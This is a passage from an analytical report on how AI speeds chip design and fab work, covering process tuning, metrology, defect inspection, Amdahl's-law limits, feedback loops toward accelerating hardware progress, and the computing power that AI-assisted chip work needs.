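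Engineers did best early, because they knew roughly which settings would work. Their progress slowed near the target, because a change that corrected one measurement often spoiled another. They changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, while the algorithms changed many at once, which worked better near the target. If the engineer handed over to the algorithm later than the best point, the total cost rose again, because the extra experiments cost more than they saved.

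A large part of the engineer's contribution was narrowing the ranges, which raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, to 0.27%.

Some rules put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers submitted four at a time on average, at $1,250 each. The algorithms also couldn't use the pictures of the etched hole. On the other hand, the researchers found the best moment to hand over only by trying several, and a company would have to guess it in advance. Kanarik and colleagues also tested only one etching step, without the drift of a real machine. Halving the cost of this step does not mean a whole new process would cost half as much.

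Lam said in 2023 that it was applying the lessons to its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from Lam, reports a much bigger gain. Its method first trains a neural network to imitate the machine. A second network learns to work backwards from the desired result to a recipe, then adjusts the recipe using results from the machine itself. The method needed five rounds with the machine, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for the senior engineer.

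This comparison is weak because the "machine" was another simulation, built from artificial data, and the older numbers come from Lam's simulator. The count of five rounds also excludes collecting the data that trained the first network, which is the expensive part on a new process.

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from a real machine. It describes using an algorithm to tune an industrial laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. The laser makes three passes, with 11 settings in total, and an expert normally needs two to four weeks to find good settings for a new product. The algorithm first judged its cuts by fast microscope checks, and began slower tests that break chips only after it had found a promising range of settings. On plain silicon, the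 process took about three weeks and three wafers, but only a technician had to be present.

These are the results on production wafers:

| Method | Wafers per hour | Chipped edges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.70 | 50% (unacceptable) |
| Standard settings, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | 1% |
| Algorithm | 3.25 | 10% |
| Algorithm, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | 5% |

The algorithm's settings were 8% faster than the engineer's, and 34% faster after an engineer had refined them. The chips were about equally strong in all three acceptable cases. The algorithm went first here and the engineer last, but the reverse order worked at Lam, so there is no general rule about who should start. Leeftink and colleagues tested each final recipe on only one wafer, and dicing is much simpler than making transistors, but the study shows that automatic tuning can work on production hardware.

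### Predicting measurements and correcting drift

Measuring the thickness of a thin film takes so long that a fab cannot do it for every wafer, according to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor. If a machine starts to drift, many bad wafers may go through before anyone notices.

In virtual metrology, engineers measure thickness on some wafers and train a model to predict it from the machine's sensor readings, such as temperature and pressure. The model then estimates the thickness for all the other wafers.

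The memory maker SK hynix has used such a system for thin films since December 2022. Gauss Labs, a start-up SK hynix has invested in, developed the software. SK hynix (2023) announced that it had reduced process variability by 21.5% on average. By early 2024 the reduction had reached 29%, and the software had made predictions for more than 50 million wafers, according to AECCafe's *Gauss Labs and SK hynix Publish the Latest Results*. That total probably counts a wafer once for each deposition step it goes through.

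SK hynix says that this also improved yield, but doesn't say by how much. The effect depends on how tight the thickness limits are. Suppose variability means the standard deviation of the thickness, and a film fails if it is more than two of the original standard deviations from the target. A 29% reduction in variability then cuts failures from about 4.6% of films to 0.5%. If the limit is three standard deviations, failures fall from 0.27% to almost zero, so yield barely improves.

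Run-to-run control uses the measurements or predictions to adjust the machine. Suppose a machine should deposit 100 nm and normally adds 2 nm per second, so the recipe runs for 50 seconds. The latest wafer has only 98 nm, which suggests a rate of 1.96 nm per second. Because the low value may be partly a measurement error, the controller might give the new result a weight of 30% and the old estimate 70%. The estimated rate is then 1.988 nm per second, and the next wafer gets 50.3 seconds, rather than the 51 seconds that the latest result alone would give. If the following wafers are also thin, the time keeps rising.

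This simple form of control doesn't require AI, but machine learning lets it use more information. TSMC condenses hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps into inputs for its models, according to Nvidia, which sells the hardware for this. Nvidia reports a significant reduction in process variation but gives no number.

When a controller relies on a model's predictions, errors in the predictions can cause errors in the wafers. Suppose a sensor ages, and the model predicts 98 nm for films that are really 100 nm thick. The controller then makes every film too thick, while the predictions show the films on target. Fabs therefore have to keep measuring some wafers directly. Gauss Labs also developed models that adapt as the process changes, but these still need correct measurements.

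### Finding defects and their causes

Inspection machines take pictures of the wafer between steps. A neural network, trained on images that engineers have labelled, sorts the marks it finds into types such as particles, scratches and broken lines. TSMC uses Nvidia's software for this. Nvidia reports that the software detects nanometre-scale defects better and that engineers have to label images and retrain the network less often when conditions change, but it again gives no figures.

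The hardest part of finding serious defects is that they are rare. Suppose a machine checks a million places, and 100 of them have a defect that would ruin a chip. A network that finds 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the good places will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 99 will be real. Engineers can make the network less sensitive, but then it misses more defects. It may also misjudge types of defects that were not in its training data, which are most likely to appear on a new manufacturing process.

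After the last step, the fab tests every chip and draws a wafer map that shows which ones failed. The pattern often suggests a cause. A ring of failures near the edge may come from uneven etching, and a curved line may come from a scratch by a handling robot. If chips fail at the same position in every exposure, the mask is a likely cause. A neural network can sort thousands of maps by pattern much faster than engineers can, though two problems on the same wafer may produce a pattern unlike the one either problem produces alone.

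Software compares the histories of good and bad wafers to find the machine at fault. If most bad wafers went through the same etching machine, engineers check that machine first. But the software checks so many possibilities that some will match by chance. With 1,500 steps and four machines for each, there are 6,000 combinations of step and machine. If each has a 1% chance of being flagged by accident, the software will wrongly flag about 60. Wafers also tend to travel in groups, so a faulty machine and the harmless one after it may have handled the same bad wafers.

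Engineers can check whether the suspected machine is at fault by sending half of a lot through it and half through another. If the problem only shows up in the final test, the answer may take weeks or months, because the wafers have to go through the remaining steps. AI can reduce the number of experiments by suggesting better ones, but it can't make the wafers move faster. Simulation can replace some experiments. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* promotes a virtual copy of the memory-making process that finds systematic failures with fewer test wafers.

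### What chipmakers report

The large chipmakers have all reported progress on yield in 2025 or 2026, except SK hynix, whose best published figures are the older ones on variability:

- Micron's newest memory process, 1γ, reached mature yields 50% faster than the one before it, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).
- Samsung raised the yield of HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory, from under 60% to 80% within months, as SamMobile (2026) reports. That gives at least a third more memory from the same number of wafers.
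- Intel's finance chief said that defect density on its future 14A process was falling faster than expected, with the best learning curve since 22 nm, according to Herm (2026), in *Thin Films This Week*. On 18A, which is already in production, Intel's chief executive said yields were "still below what I want them to be", as quoted on SemiWiki.
- TSMC's future A14 process is progressing faster than its 2 nm process did at the same stage, according to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*.

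Of these four companies, Micron makes the clearest connection with AI. It analysed five times as many wafer images as a year earlier and doubled the useful data from its machines, and it says that both improve yield. But it does not say how much they contributed to 1γ's faster start. Micron also says that yields rose faster with each of several earlier generations, so growing experience may explain part of the gain. Better instruments matter too, and Samsung and SK hynix are both buying new inspection and analysis equipment to raise their yields, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 반도체 수율 확보 총력…'분석실' 대거 업그레이드*.

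None of these companies has published a comparison that separates the effect of AI from everything else. They could easily make one by using AI control on half of their machines for a few months, and they probably have. They keep extending these systems, which suggests that the results were good, but outsiders can't tell from that whether yield rose by half a percentage point or by ten.

Fabs have good reasons to keep yields secret. A customer who knows the yield can work out what a chip costs to make and ask for a lower price. Rivals could learn how mature a new process is, and a low yield could scare off customers and investors.

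Most public figures are therefore estimates, and they often disagree. Wccftech's *Samsung 2nm GAA yields climb more than 3 times reach 60 percent* puts the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process at 60 to 70%, while an analyst quoted on SemiWiki put it below 40%. Even a correct percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the chip's size. By the simple formula, a process that yields 60% on a 1 cm² phone chip would yield less than 2% on an 8 cm² AI chip that has no spare blocks.

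AI can also increase output without changing the yield. TSMC uses Nvidia's H200 chips to schedule the path of wafers through its fabs. Better scheduling keeps expensive machines busy, so the fab can process more wafers. Nvidia reports "notable improvements in fab productivity", but again gives no number.

A faster ramp adds chips for a limited time. Suppose a new process normally goes from 13 to 29 good AI chips per wafer over 12 months, at a steady pace. If AI made the improvement 50% faster, the fab would reach 29 after eight months and make about 13% more chips in that first year. After that, its output would be the same as without AI, unless AI also raised the final yield.

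## From faster tasks to faster hardware progress

AI now makes some design tasks several times faster and some fab experiments cheaper. A chip programme also includes many tasks that AI barely affects, so the programme as a whole speeds up much less.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate the overall effect:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speedup of the whole job, p is the share of the original time that the improved part takes, and s is the speedup of that part.

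An illustrative chip programme takes 30 months, with 18 months for design and 12 for manufacture and testing. Design takes 60% of the time, so p = 0.6. If AI halves the design time, S = 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43, and the programme takes 21 months. If AI made design instantaneous, S would be 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the programme would still take 12 months.

| What AI speeds up | Original time (months) | Speedup of that part | New programme length (months) | Overall speedup |
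|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing testbenches | 2 | 10 times | 28.2 | 1.06 times |
| All verification | 9 | 2 times | 25.5 | 1.18 times |
| All design | 18 | 2 times | 21 | 1.43 times |
| All design | 18 | 10 times | 13.8 | 2.17 times |
| All design | 18 | Instantaneous | 12 | 2.5 times |

The calculation assumes that the stages follow one another and the amount of work stays the same. In practice, stages overlap, so speeding up a task that nobody is waiting for does not shorten the project. A team with faster tools may also decide to build a more complicated chip, which would add work.

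Preventing mistakes can matter as much as working faster. If a design flaw would force a re-spin that adds six months, catching it before tape-out saves as much time as making the whole design stage 1.5 times as fast. Few chips in Siemens's 2026 survey worked the first time, so catching flaws earlier could save a lot of time.

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law for research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks done by machines and tasks done by people. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the others. When this bottleneck effect is strictest, Jones's formula for a fixed budget becomes Amdahl's law. When it is milder, a laboratory gains more because it can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. With one intermediate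 value for the strength of the bottlenecks, unlimited AI on 60% of the tasks makes progress 6.25 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times under Amdahl's law.

A chip designer can use its savings to hire more verification engineers, so the milder version may suit design. The strict version suits manufacturing better, because extra spending can't get a wafer finished in a week.

### Stages that are hard to shorten

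A fab builds a chip layer by layer and has to finish each layer before starting the next. An urgent batch can go ahead of others at each machine, but the etching, coating and heating still take time.

This also slows research on new processes. Suppose engineers need eight rounds of experiments, each round takes three months in the fab, and each depends on the results of the last. The fab time alone is two years. If AI cuts the analysis after each round from a week to a day, it saves less than seven weeks over the eight rounds. If it chooses the experiments so well that four rounds are enough, it saves a year of fab time.

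New equipment takes longer still. If AI helps ASML design a better lithography machine, ASML has to build it and a fab has to install it before it prints any chips. New fabs take years to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a new chip design can often go into production without these delays. AI's help with chip design should therefore reach customers well before its help with equipment does.

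### A head start or a faster pace

Even a large time saving may give only a one-time gain in chip performance. Suppose chip performance doubles every two years, and AI shortens a company's chip development programme from 30 months to 21. If the company keeps releasing chips at the same intervals, each one arrives nine months earlier. At any given date, its chips perform about 30% better than they would have without AI, but this lead doesn't grow.

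The lead does grow if performance improves 1.43 times as fast, so that it doubles about every 17 months:

| | Performance after 5 years (today = 1) | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 5.7 | 32 |
| Each chip nine months earlier | 7.3 | 41 |
| Improvement 1.43 times as fast | 11.9 | 141 |

To sustain the faster pace, the company has to start new generations more often, and each has to improve on the last by as much as before. That takes a steady supply of new ideas and better manufacturing processes, as well as faster engineering. OpenAI's 10% reduction in the area of Jalapeño's matrix unit is a one-off gain. The next chip can keep it, but a second 10% will probably be harder to find.

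A third possibility is acceleration, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers. This requires a feedback loop in which better AI leads to better chips, which in turn lead to better AI.

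### Three feedback loops

Forethought's analysis distinguishes three such loops:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delays | Chance that the loop alone would sustain acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves the algorithms, data and training of AI | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into fabs, and many more to make enough chips | About 65% | About a million times |
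| Chip production | Builds and runs fabs with robots, including the supply of raw materials | Years to build fabs | About 80% | About 100,000 times with energy captured on Earth |

These chances apply only once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last, so the loops that look most likely to accelerate would start latest. Each cycle of those loops would also take the longest.

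*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the percentages. It uses r, the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In that total, 100 people working for two years count as much as 200 working for one.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In a simple case, AI does all chip research, and chips that are twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers. If r = 1, doubling the total research done makes chips twice as good, which doubles the workforce. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, so it takes as long as the last. If r = 3, each doubling of research makes chips eight times as good, and eight times the workforce finishes twice the work in a quarter of the time. If r = 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4 times, so each doubling takes longer than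 the last.

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues estimate r in five steps:

1. In recent history, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research went with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, so r is about 5.
2. AI would replace the researchers' thinking but not their equipment. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to about 3.
3. Better chips can run more AI researchers and can also train more capable ones. Counting both roughly doubles r, to 6.
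4. The easiest discoveries come first, so they reduce r to about 4.
5. Some experts think that today's chip technology is close to its limits. Davidson and colleagues reduce r again for this, without giving a number, but still think it is comfortably above 1.

The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which already makes r about 1. If the robots also help improve robot technology, r is higher. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

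Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements rather than calculated results. The third step deserves particular caution because it doubles r based on an assumed link between computing power and research ability.

### Diminishing returns

Chip research has become much harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the study estimated that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

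Much the same history produces Davidson and colleagues' high value of r, so this is weaker evidence against acceleration than it may seem. A fall of 6.8% a year compounds to a factor of 18 in about 41 years. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times in that period, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers.

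So the two findings are compatible. If the number of researchers stays fixed, progress slows, as Cunningham and colleagues also note for semiconductors. But if better chips automatically supply more researchers, progress can speed up even though each discovery takes more work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that automated research could outweigh the growing difficulty, but that it is unclear whether it will.

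A stronger objection is that this progress came from much higher spending on machines and factories as well as from research. *Below the Surface* (2026) notes that production technology became exponentially more expensive as chips approached atomic limits, and that the two causes of the slowdown are hard to separate. If much of the past improvement came from that spending, extra research will achieve less than the historical trend suggests.

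Davidson and colleagues try to correct for this in their second step, but they assume that more thinking can partly make up for a lack of equipment. Suppose it can't, and the other 40% of the work always takes the same time. By Amdahl's law, unlimited AI would then make research at most 2.5 times as fast. This would be a very useful one-off speedup, but research would not keep getting faster.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that doubling yearly spending on hardware research makes progress only about 10% faster. This figure can't be compared directly with r, which describes the long run, and it is based on data from a chess program rather than chips. It is also low partly because the model adjusts for the fact that doubling spending buys less than twice as much human labour. AI researchers might be easier to add, and without that adjustment the gain would be about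 32%.

### Experiments, capital and know-how

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another problem: many researchers working at once may achieve less than the usual models assume. This seems especially likely in a fab, where a million AI researchers would still have to wait for the same wafers. They could run simulations and plan better experiments while they wait, but a simulation of a new material can only be as accurate as the measurements it is based on.

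Delays also limit how fast a loop can become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI does the research that makes computers faster, and the faster computers speed up the AI. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so speed would be infinite after four years.

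Now suppose that no doubling can take less than six months, because the fabs need that long. After four years, computers are only 16 times as fast. They then become four times as fast every year, so growth is extraordinary but no longer accelerating. Ord thinks such a minimum delay is likely, and gives examples of loops that take anywhere from seconds, for improving the software around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to EUV lithography.

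Forethought replies that AI would shorten the delays too. It would automate the quickest parts first, and the resulting progress would help speed up the slower ones. The software loop might also produce very capable AI before the chip loops complete a single cycle. The claim that AI would shorten delays is plausible for those caused by planning or poor coordination, but less so for the time a chemical process takes.

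The high cost of fabs is another obstacle. The usual answer is that better AI makes the economy richer, and some of the extra income pays for more fabs and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a simulation. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. But that result comes mostly from software, so it offers little support for a feedback loop that depends on chips.

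The last obstacle is know-how. Forethought acknowledges that experienced chip researchers pass on much of their knowledge in person, so AI companies have little of it to train on. One answer is to put agents to work inside chip companies, where they can learn from each customer's own projects. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an industry overview by an investment publication, ChipAgents has installed its product at more than 120 semiconductor companies.

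The 65% estimate for chip technology seems too high because it gives little weight to experiments and equipment that more thinking cannot replace. The 80% estimate for production is easier to defend in principle, but it depends on robots that can build and run an entire chip industry.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but has recently been increasing. AI has automated much less of chip research, and the delays there are longer, so the chip loops probably add little to the pace of AI progress for now.

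### Have chip projects become faster?

Good evidence of a general speedup would be data from many companies on the time between the same two points, such as the start of architecture work and tape-out, for chips of similar difficulty. No such public dataset appears to exist.

Huxiu reports that AI is cutting chip design times from 18–24 months to less than a year, but its main example is Jalapeño. Huxiu's figures suggest that a saving that large would be hard to achieve. Writing and verifying the RTL takes 12 to 14 months of a two-year project, which leaves 10 to 12 months for the other tasks. If these stages run one after another, the RTL work would have to take almost no time to bring the total below a year. If AI halved the time spent on RTL work, the project would still take about 17 or 18 months.

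The best industry-wide evidence on both AI use and its results is Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification* (2026). It found that 82.8% of respondents used AI in verification beyond trials, most often to find the causes of bugs, write tests and measure coverage. Only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the process. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, data quality and a lack of trust in the results, rather than cost.

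Users most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. But most projects were still behind schedule, Verification Academy reports, and the share of chips that worked the first time had fallen since 2024. In the 2022 survey, 66% of projects were late, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, though the two editions of the survey are not directly comparable.

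AI could still be helping despite these results. A team that expects help from AI may promise an earlier date and miss it, yet still finish sooner than it would have without AI. Chips have also become harder to verify. According to Verification Academy, better tools and methods roughly kept up with growing designs for most of the past 20 years, and first-time success stayed fairly stable. Without AI, the recent decline might have been even worse. We can't tell from the survey, because it does not compare similar projects with and without AI.

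AI has not clearly made new AI chips appear more often either. Nvidia introduced its Ampere generation in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, with upgraded versions in between. Google was already taping out a TPU every 12 to 14 months from 2020 to 2022, before language-model agents could help.

Release dates are also a poor measure of design speed. Nvidia aims to improve its products every year, although Rubin took about three years to develop. It can do this because several teams work on different generations at once. A company with enough money can release chips more often by adding another team, even if each project takes as long as before.

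Research productivity would be a better test, since it compares the improvement in chips with the effort behind it. But Bloom and colleagues published their figures before the current design agents existed, so those figures can only serve as a baseline. A new estimate would have to count both the engineers and the computing power that AI uses for research. Otherwise, a company that replaced half its engineers with an equally expensive AI system would seem to have doubled its productivity, even if its chips improved no faster than before.

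If research productivity keeps falling by 6.8% a year, in line with the old trend, AI that makes every chip researcher twice as productive will offset about ten years of decline. To raise the pace of improvement for longer than that, AI has to keep getting better at chip research.

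## How much computing power AI-assisted chip work needs

Selling AI chips to a rival speeds up its chip design only if a shortage of AI chips would otherwise slow that work. The number of chips needed depends on whether the rival runs an existing language model, adapts one by training it further on chip-design data, or trains a new frontier model, meaning one that competes with the best in the world.

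The estimates below are all in hours on Nvidia's H200 chip so that they can be compared. An H200 can do up to 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, about eight times as many as the V100s in the AlphaChip tests. For models priced by use, the price gives a rough upper limit on H200 time. Assuming an H200 rents for $3 an hour and the model's owner does not sell at a loss, each dollar pays for at most 20 minutes.

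### What agents use

An agent can design a very simple processor for a few dollars. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu had Anthropic's Claude models design two RISC-V processors without multipliers and produce four layouts. The four runs took 2 hours 34 minutes on a desktop computer without a GPU, while the models ran in Anthropic's data centres. The models processed about 25 million tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, for $9.80.

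That cost is probably too low. Hsu counted only 12,000 tokens of output, but one of the processors alone has 742 lines of code. But even 100 times as much output would have added only about $18. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) reports about a million tokens per simple processor, with engineers helping the agent.

In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) had Claude add three groups of instructions to MegaBOOM, an open-source processor much more complex than VerCore. The model use cost $5 for the simplest group and $46 for the most difficult. In another experiment, 14 rounds of timing improvements cost $202 and doubled the processor's clock rate on an old 130 nm process.

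A far larger figure, best treated as a high estimate, comes from coverage of VerCore. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that the design required "many tens of billions of tokens", and Hsu repeats this. But Krishna and colleagues give that number as the amount of text their agent must be able to handle, not as a count for VerCore. Fifty billion tokens in 12 hours would be more than a million per second, and would cost $20,000 to $147,000 at the average prices per token in Hsu's and Cui and colleagues' experiments.

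### Estimates for each use

All the figures in the last column are estimates.

| Use | Published figure | Conversion | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning tool settings | 3.7 hours per complete layout run (Chen and Han) | 100 runs take 370 hours on ordinary processors; choosing the settings takes little computing | Under 1 |
| Placing one block's macros with AlphaChip | 8 V100s for 35 to 189 hours (Cheng and colleagues) | 8 V100s = 1 H200 | 35 to 190 |
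| Agent designs simple processors, four layouts | $9.80 (Hsu) | $3 per hour, plus an allowance for uncounted output | 3 to 10 |
| Agent extends a complex processor | $5 to $46 (Cui and colleagues) | $3 per hour | 2 to 15 |
| Agent improves a processor's timing | $202 (Cui and colleagues) | $3 per hour | 67 |
| Agent designs VerCore, high estimate | Tens of billions of tokens (Tom's Hardware) | 50 billion tokens at $0.39 to $2.93 per million | 6,600 to 49,000 |
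| Large search for better adders | 32,000 GPU-hours (Nvidia) | 3.2 to 8 GPUs = 1 H200 | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Mask correction for one advanced chip | 350 H100 systems replace 40,000 CPU systems (Nvidia) | 750 hours, with 1 to 8 GPUs per system | 260,000 to 2.1 million |
| Defect inspection in one large fab for a year | None | See below | Under 25,000 |
| Adapting a model to chip design | None | See below | 7,000 |
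| Training a frontier model | None | See below | 700 million |

The range for the adder search is wide because the GPUs could have been V100s or the faster A100s. Mask correction takes more computing power than any other task except training a frontier model. If a country's fabs made masks for 20 new advanced chips a year, doing all the calculations on GPUs would occupy 600 to 4,800 H200s. But ordinary processors can do these calculations too, so a shortage of AI chips would make mask correction slower or more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

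Suppose a fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and takes 50,000 pictures of each to inspect it. That is about 950 pictures per second. A common type of image-recognition network needs about 8 billion calculations per picture, so one H200 running at 30% of its top speed could process more than 30 times as many pictures as the fab takes. A network 100 times as large would need only three H200s.

Training a language model takes about six calculations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of chip-design data therefore takes about 10^22 calculations. Ten H200s running at 40% of their top speed could do this in a month.

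Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use to train their frontier models. If training one takes 10^27 calculations, it would keep about 80,000 H200s busy for a year. That is almost 100,000 times as much computing as adapting the smaller model takes, and the company would need more for the experiments beforehand.

### What 10,000 chips could do

By May 2026, the US had approved 879,868 AI chips for China. Setting aside 10,000 of them for chip design would take about 1.1% of the total.

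If they were all H200s, they would provide 87.6 million H200-hours a year. That would be enough for about 40 sets of masks or 1,800 processors like VerCore, using the high estimate for each, or for 12,000 adapted models. But training the frontier model would take them about eight years.

They could also run many agents. Cui and colleagues' timing experiment lasted at most 112 hours, so it cost about $1.80 an hour, enough to rent 0.6 of an H200. OpenAI's engineers start hundreds of agents overnight. At 0.6 of an H200 each, 500 agents would need about 300 H200s, and 10,000 H200s could run almost 17,000 agents at once.

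A country with far fewer AI chips than the US could therefore still use AI widely in chip design, as long as the models it can run are good enough.

### Open-weight and frontier models

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. The large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have about 670 billion parameters. At one byte each, those parameters fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips, and many engineers can share that server.

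Li and colleagues tested both kinds of model on PDAGENT-BENCH, the physical-design benchmark described earlier. These are the best scores when each model had one attempt:

| Task | Best open-weight model | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 74% | 83% |
| Root-cause analysis | 61% | 76% |
| Reading reports | 33% | 75% |
| Scripts for Synopsys layout software | 34% | 46% |
| Scripts for Cadence layout software | 26% | 42% |
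| Scripts for formal verification | 46% | 82% |

The proprietary models were clearly better, but the gap varies a lot. Li and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 did up to four times as well as the strongest open model at writing layout scripts, though that comparison is with a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. Its scores were only 1.3 to 1.6 times DeepSeek's best. On the Synopsys scripts, DeepSeek's model practically tied with Claude Opus 4.7. The gap in reading reports is large partly because the DeepSeek models could not process images, so the smaller Qwen models were the only open models that took that test.

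Better instructions may close part of the gap. In about 92% of the failed scripts, the model chose the right command but got its options wrong. Access to the software's manual could often fix such errors. The macro placement described earlier, which used expert instructions, needed a model with only 8 billion parameters.

A team can also combine models. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo used a Qwen model to write and analyse a processor's code, and GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 to assign the tasks and review the results. People set the goals. The finished processor scored 12% more CoreMark points per megahertz than the best published open-source design in their comparison. This suggests that a frontier model may be needed for only a small part of the work. However, they did not try Qwen alone, so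 the experiment does not show how much the frontier models added.

Secrecy gives chip companies another reason to run models themselves. Cui and colleagues could not give Claude the timing reports for a commercial 16 nm process because its data must not go to public frontier models, so Claude worked only from the 130 nm reports. Claude's first change improved the slowest path on the 16 nm process by about 70%, but none of its later changes helped there. An open-weight model on a company's own servers could have read the 16 nm reports.

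Open-weight models therefore seem good enough for much of the routine work, especially with expert instructions and reliable checks. Frontier models have a larger advantage in diagnosing problems and probably in planning a whole design. No published test compares the two on a complete commercial chip, so it is uncertain how much that advantage matters for a real project.

### Work that runs on ordinary processors

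More AI chips would speed up only some parts of the work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026), logic simulation, formal verification and parts of the layout process still depend on ordinary processors (CPUs), because these tasks need fast individual cores and efficient memory. Nvidia is adapting Cadence and Synopsys programs to its CPUs, and reports that two of the programs run 1.5 times as fast on those CPUs.

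Agents increase demand for CPUs because they run these programs so often. Nvidia, which sells both kinds of processor, describes the CPU as part of the critical path because the agent has to wait for each program to finish before taking the next step.

AI-assisted chip work can rely heavily on CPUs. Cui and colleagues used up to 1,024 CPU cores on 28 machines to check the new instructions. Comparing the processor with a reference simulator took 50 to 66% of total machine time, and generating tests took another quarter to a third. Even AlphaChip, which trains on GPUs, needs many CPUs. Cheng and colleagues estimate that renting its machines costs about $33 an hour, and almost half of that pays for the CPU servers that generate practice layouts.

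FPGAs can speed up testing. Itoh and Kadomoto needed 3.91 hours to run a full performance test in simulation on one CPU thread, but 24.5 minutes on an FPGA, including preparation time. Full tests matter because short ones can mislead an agent. One change to the processor looked like an improvement in a test of 10 repetitions, but over 8,000 repetitions it made the processor take 10% more clock cycles, with the slowdown starting at repetition 238.

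Suppose an agent spends 30 minutes thinking and then waits four hours for a simulation. Doubling the speed of the language model would save 15 minutes out of four and a half hours, or about 6%. Using an FPGA for the simulation would save more than three hours.

### If more computing keeps helping

The estimates could still be much too low for large commercial chips. Tom's Hardware reports that computing needs grow faster than the complexity of the design. The evidence from Verkor is mixed. Krishna and colleagues say the second version of their agent can handle tasks 80 times as large, while VerTQ used only 12 times as many tokens as VerCore, but the language models had also improved in between. If VerCore really took 50 billion tokens, a project that needed 1,000 times as many tokens as VerTQ would occupy 9,000 to 67,000 H200s for a year. A few projects of that size would make a shortage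 of AI chips a serious problem.

A company might also want to search for circuit improvements, as OpenAI did for Jalapeño, for as long as it keeps finding them, but returns usually diminish. In the earlier example of random tool settings, the best of 100 runs used about 5% less power than average. The best of 10,000 would use about 8% less, and the best of a million about 10% less. A program that learns from its results should do better, but it can also run out of improvements. In Cui and colleagues' timing experiment, the best version came in the seventh round, so about half of the $202 was spent without further gain.

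Chip design also competes with other uses of scarce AI chips, such as serving customers and training models. An agent like the one in the timing experiment would cost about $16,000 a year to run continuously. If a shortage made AI chips four times as expensive, that would rise to about $63,000, and some companies would use fewer agents. A government that wanted to protect its chip industry could prevent this by reserving AI chips for design work, and 10,000 would support a lot of it unless the projects became very large.

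A shortage would do more harm if competitive chip design came to depend on frontier models that a country could neither train nor access from abroad. Reserving 1.1% of the approved chips would then not be enough, because the country would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train such a model, although it would probably train one for many other purposes too.

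## What limits China's chip industry, and where AI could help

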